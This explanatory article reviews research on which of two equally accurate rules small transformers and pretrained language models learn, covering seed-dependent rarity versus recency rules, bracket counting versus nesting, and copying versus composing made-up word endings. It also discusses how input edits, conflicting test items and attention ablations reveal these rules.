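To separate the rules, Liao and Liang keep the first copy of the old value and change all its other copies to the new value. If the old value appeared *R* times and the new value once, the old value now appears once and the new value *R* times. The example becomes:

"Anna hat red. Ben coat grey. Anna hat blue. Anna hat blue. Cara scarf green. Anna hat?"

| Rule for Anna's hat | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit |
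|---|---|---|
| Latest value | blue | blue |
| Rarest value | blue | red |
| Most frequent value | red | blue |
| First value | red | red |

The right answer is still "blue", and the document has the same length as before. Only the rarity rule now gives a wrong answer that it did not give before. Liao and Liang measure how the edit changes the odds of the old value relative to the new one:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{old})}{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{new})} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{original}}(\text{old})}{p_{\text{original}}(\text{new})}$$

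Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 1 per cent and "blue" 98 per cent before the edit, then 3 and 96 per cent after it. The change is +1.1 nats, so the model gives some weight to rarity, even though it still answers "blue". A model that used only recency would show no change, and one that favoured repeated values would show a negative change. As a control, Liao and Liang made the same edit to an attribute that the question was not about, and the typical change was at most 0.015 nats.

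### Equal accuracy and different rules

Liao and Liang trained transformers with 26 million parameters in 25 settings. Each setting paired one of five copy counts for the old value (3 to 16) with one of five typical distances between the last update and the question. They trained three models per setting, with different random seeds, and all 75 were at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

For each model, they calculated the share of edited documents on which the old value's relative odds rose. A share near 1 indicates sensitivity to rarity, and a share near 0 indicates that repetition makes a value more likely. In 13 of the 25 settings, the shares from the three seeds differed by more than 0.3. The widest range was in a setting with three copies, where the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. Sampling error was only about 0.025, so a researcher who trained just one of these models could have confidently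 drawn a conclusion that another seed would contradict.

The share reflects how often the odds rose but not by how much, so it can exaggerate a difference. In the model with a share of 0.098, the typical change was −0.024 nats, which lowers the old value's relative odds by about 2 per cent. In the model with a share of 0.477, the typical change was practically zero. Both models therefore behaved almost as if they used recency alone. The third was clearly different, because the edit typically multiplied the odds by 2.4 in documents with fewer copies and by 4.4 in documents with more.

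Models with similar shares can also differ. In one setting with eight copies, all three shares were above 0.98, but the typical change was about 0.6 nats in one model and more than 4 nats in another. Seeds therefore affected the models in more than the 13 settings, although many of the differences were in how much weight a model gave to rarity rather than in which of two pure rules it followed.

The training data evidently made some outcomes much more likely than others, so Liao and Liang's conclusion that the data determine only when a mechanism appears, and not which one, is too strong. The average share rose from 0.479 with three copies to 0.962 with twelve, and in four of the five settings with twelve copies, the seeds differed by less than 0.05. Repetition may not be the reason, though, because documents with more copies also mention fewer different attributes. When Liao and Liang shortened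 the documents with eight copies to match the number of attributes in those with sixteen, the share rose from between 0.45 and 0.76 to at least 0.95 in all three seeds.

The share also depends on training length. Doubling the training schedule changed it by up to 0.55 in one setting. In another model, the share rose from 0.34 to 0.86 between steps 10,000 and 12,000, while accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

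This is a single study of small models on one artificial language. It also lacks a comparison in which the training data favour one of the two rules. Adding documents in which the latest value is repeated would penalise the rarity rule. If the differences between seeds then disappeared, that would support the explanation that they arise because both rules have the same training loss.

### A shortcut based on position

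Before the models learned to look up the attribute in the question, many of them used a simpler rule, which was to copy whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end. Each statement has four tokens (entity, attribute, value and separator), and so does the question. If *d* statements come between the last update and the question, the answer is always this many tokens from the end:

$$4d + 6$$

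In the example, one statement comes in between, so "blue" is the tenth token from the end. If *d* is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the answer is the 10th, 14th or 18th token from the end. A model that always copied the value at one of these positions would be right a third of the time. The maximum accuracy of this shortcut is one divided by the number of possible distances, or 5.9 per cent in the settings with 17 distances.

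Two models trained with only two copies of the old value levelled off at 32.6 and 32.5 per cent accuracy, very close to the ceiling of 33.3. To check that the models weren't looking up attributes, Liao and Liang measured how well they predicted a repeated value earlier in the document, where this shortcut didn't help. These two models were right at most 0.2 per cent of the time. In settings with more possible distances, accuracy was further from the ceiling, reaching about 70 per cent of it in two cases and almost none of it in a third.

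Testing a model at this stage gives a misleading result. In the last test before lookup appeared, the edit lowered the old value's odds on more than 80 per cent of documents in 32 of the 75 runs. The models had no working lookup, so they could not have been comparing the attribute's values, although the result looks like a preference for frequent values.

Position could explain the result. In the example, the 14th token from the end is the third "red", which the edit changes to "blue". A model that always copies the token in that position would switch from "red" to "blue" without counting anything. Liao and Liang could not test this explanation because they did not know which position each model used.

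Lookup appeared at fairly consistent times. Averaged over the five distances, it took about 4,200 to 6,100 steps with three copies, depending on the seed, and about 400 steps with twelve or sixteen. But the edit test can still be unreliable after lookup appears. In the model whose share rose to 0.86 at step 12,000, lookup was already perfect at step 5,000.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found similar variation in another task where two rules fit the training data. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could check either that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. Every training string either passed both tests or failed both.

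All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings like those in training. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. Most models consistently followed one rule or the other. One-layer models never learned nesting, while models with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the seed and the training settings.

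Some one-layer models accepted every one of these new strings that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it would have wrongly accepted half of those that should be rejected. A model may therefore classify conflicting items by a rule that it doesn't use on ordinary ones.

Li and colleagues could often use a model's attention on ordinary strings to predict which rule it would apply to new ones. Models with heads that tracked violations of nesting usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings as well. This counts against Liao and Liang's claim that no attention pattern can separate two rules that always give the same answer, since such rules can still require different computations. But ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, so an attention pattern can predict a model's behaviour without causing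 it.

### Questions on which the rules conflict

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a test that shows a learner three of the four combinations of two features, such as colour and shape, and asks about the fourth. Suppose red squares and red circles belong to group A, and blue squares belong to group B. A learner that uses colour puts a blue circle in group B, but one that relies on overall similarity has no preference, because a blue circle shares its colour with the blue squares and its shape with the red circles.

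*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applied this test to transformers. The models followed the rule when the three combinations were in their training data, but relied on similarity when they were in the prompt. Training on sequences that required the rule overcame this tendency.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, adapted the test for language models. Their prompts contain made-up words whose endings depend on size and number. In one example, "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt shows each ending separately on a made-up word, then shows three of the four combinations:

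| | One | Many |
|---|---|---|
| Small | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| Big | zud-or-um | ? |

The model has to give the form of "wug" for "big many". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". The example that shares the word "big" is "zud-or-um", and copying its endings gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt uses new words and endings, so a model can't memorise the answers.

An induction circuit would favour the copied answer, "wug-or-um", because "-um" is the only ending that has followed "-or" in the prompt. An in-context unigram would also favour it, because "-um" appears three times and "-nak" twice. A preference for "wug-or-um" therefore shows that the model isn't applying the definitions, but it doesn't show whether the model is matching the example or just repeating the more common ending.

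### Copying and composing in 17 models

Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers in 17 models. Copying models gave the copied answer at least 70 per cent of the two answers' combined probability, and composing models gave it at most 30 per cent.

| Group | Models | Correct form ranked first of four (%) | Correct form written without options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 6 | 1 to 12 | 0 to 5 |
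| In between | 3 | 11 to 34 | 1 to 6 |
| Composing | 8 | 69 to 100 | 30 to 93 |

Model size does not explain why some models copy and others compose, since Pythia-12B copies and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B composes. However, five of the six copying models belong to the Pythia family and had similar training, so the six provide less independent evidence than six unrelated models would.

To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the position that produces the answer to particular words. They measured how this changed the log-probability of the correct form minus that of the copied form. This difference is positive when the model gives a higher probability to the correct form.

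- In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the "-um" of the closest example raised this difference from −2.1 to +2.6 nats.
- In Qwen3-8B, blocking the word "many" in the question lowered it from +8.9 to −1.5 nats.

The pattern was similar across models. In the Pythia models that copied, the closest ending had about twice the effect of the requested value ("many" in the example), while in models that composed, the requested value had several times the effect of the closest ending.

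The Pythia result also helps to separate matching from counting. With the endings in the closest example blocked, the model can attend to equal numbers of "-um" and "-nak", so a model that only counted endings should have no preference. Pythia-2.8B preferred the correct form, "-nak", so it had some information that favoured this ending but normally gave more weight to the example. Qwen3-8B also had a tendency to copy, since it preferred the copied form once it could no longer attend to "many".

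### The order of change in OLMo-2-7B

Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-2-7B. The table shows when the model reached each threshold.

| Change | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Usually copies the new made-up word correctly | 11 billion |
| Usually gives the right size ending when asked for it alone | 76 billion |
| Writes at least half of the combinations shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
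| Usually gives the right number ending when asked for it alone | 338 billion |
| Requested value has more effect than the closest ending | 336 to 630 billion |
| Ranks the missing form first of four more than 25 per cent of the time | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing form at least 15 per cent of the time | 3.6 trillion |

The model could therefore do each part of the task long before it could reliably combine them. A test that measured only whether the model chose the right form would not have shown the change in what determined its answer.

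The long delay before accuracy rose above chance is harder to interpret. Guessing would score 25 per cent and always copying would score zero, so a model can improve for a long time while still below chance. By 630 billion tokens, the correct and copied forms were already about equally probable. The final delay may also partly reflect how models complete a form. The released OLMo-2-7B ranked the correct form first on 69 per cent of prompts but wrote it on only 30 per cent, and 63 per cent of its outputs had just one ending.

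The order also depended on the task and the training. When Yang and colleagues used short codes instead of made-up words, the requested value began to control the model's answer at about the same time as accuracy rose above chance. Fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B on the original task produced both changes within 20 steps. Of 17 sets of checkpoints from different training runs, seven ended with above-chance accuracy, but only three met all of the researchers' criteria for the order seen in OLMo-2-7B.

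### Why silencing the copying heads was not enough

If copying merely hid the right answer, disabling the heads that favoured copying should have revealed it. Yang and colleagues tested this in several ways. Silencing the five heads that most favoured the copied answer shifted probability towards the correct form, but models that copied still preferred the copied answer. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the outputs of the 16 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy on shown combinations from 81 to 56 per cent and raised accuracy on missing forms only from 5 to 11 per cent.

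They also continued training SmolLM2-360M with a penalty on attention from ten copying heads to the closest ending. The heads' attention to that ending fell from about a third to less than 1 per cent, but the model never wrote the missing form.

Making "-um" less likely isn't enough to produce "-nak", because the model still has to find the ending for "many" and put it after the ending for "big". Another experiment suggests that the Pythia models could identify the requested value but couldn't find and place its ending. The researchers replaced the activations for the requested value with those from a prompt that asked for the other value. The models then wrote the form for the new value 59 to 69 per cent of the time if the prompt had shown that combination, but at most 8 per cent of the time if it had not.

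The silencing experiments don't prove that the ability that seemed to be missing was completely absent. The selected heads accounted for only part of the effect of blocking attention, and other connections in a model may do the same job. Blocking every head's attention to the closest ending made Pythia-2.8B prefer the correct form to the copied one. Asking it to write the form under the same conditions would show how much it could do without copying.

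Training on examples was more effective. Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B on a further billion tokens, 3 per cent of which came from synthetic documents that defined endings and then used them. The model then produced the missing form 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent after the same amount of further training on ordinary text. The synthetic documents had the same format as the test, however, and the model did not improve on five other tasks that required it to combine information.

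### Editing inputs or choosing conflicting items

Liao and Liang's edit compares two versions of the same document, so it can detect a small sensitivity to rarity even if the model's answer stays the same. It works best when researchers control the training data and know that the two rules always agree in it. But it also creates a kind of document the model has never seen, in which the right answer appears several times before the question. In some models, the old and new values together received only about 60 per cent of the probability on edited documents, which suggests that the edit affected more than the model's choice between the two rules.

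Yang and colleagues' items require no access to the training data, so they can be used to test existing language models. Each item also has a correct answer to score the model against. But the items separate only the rules the researchers thought to compare, and several simpler rules may give the same wrong answer, as matching the closest example and counting endings do here. Showing extra "small many" words would separate those two explanations, because it would make "-nak" the more common ending without changing what follows "-or".
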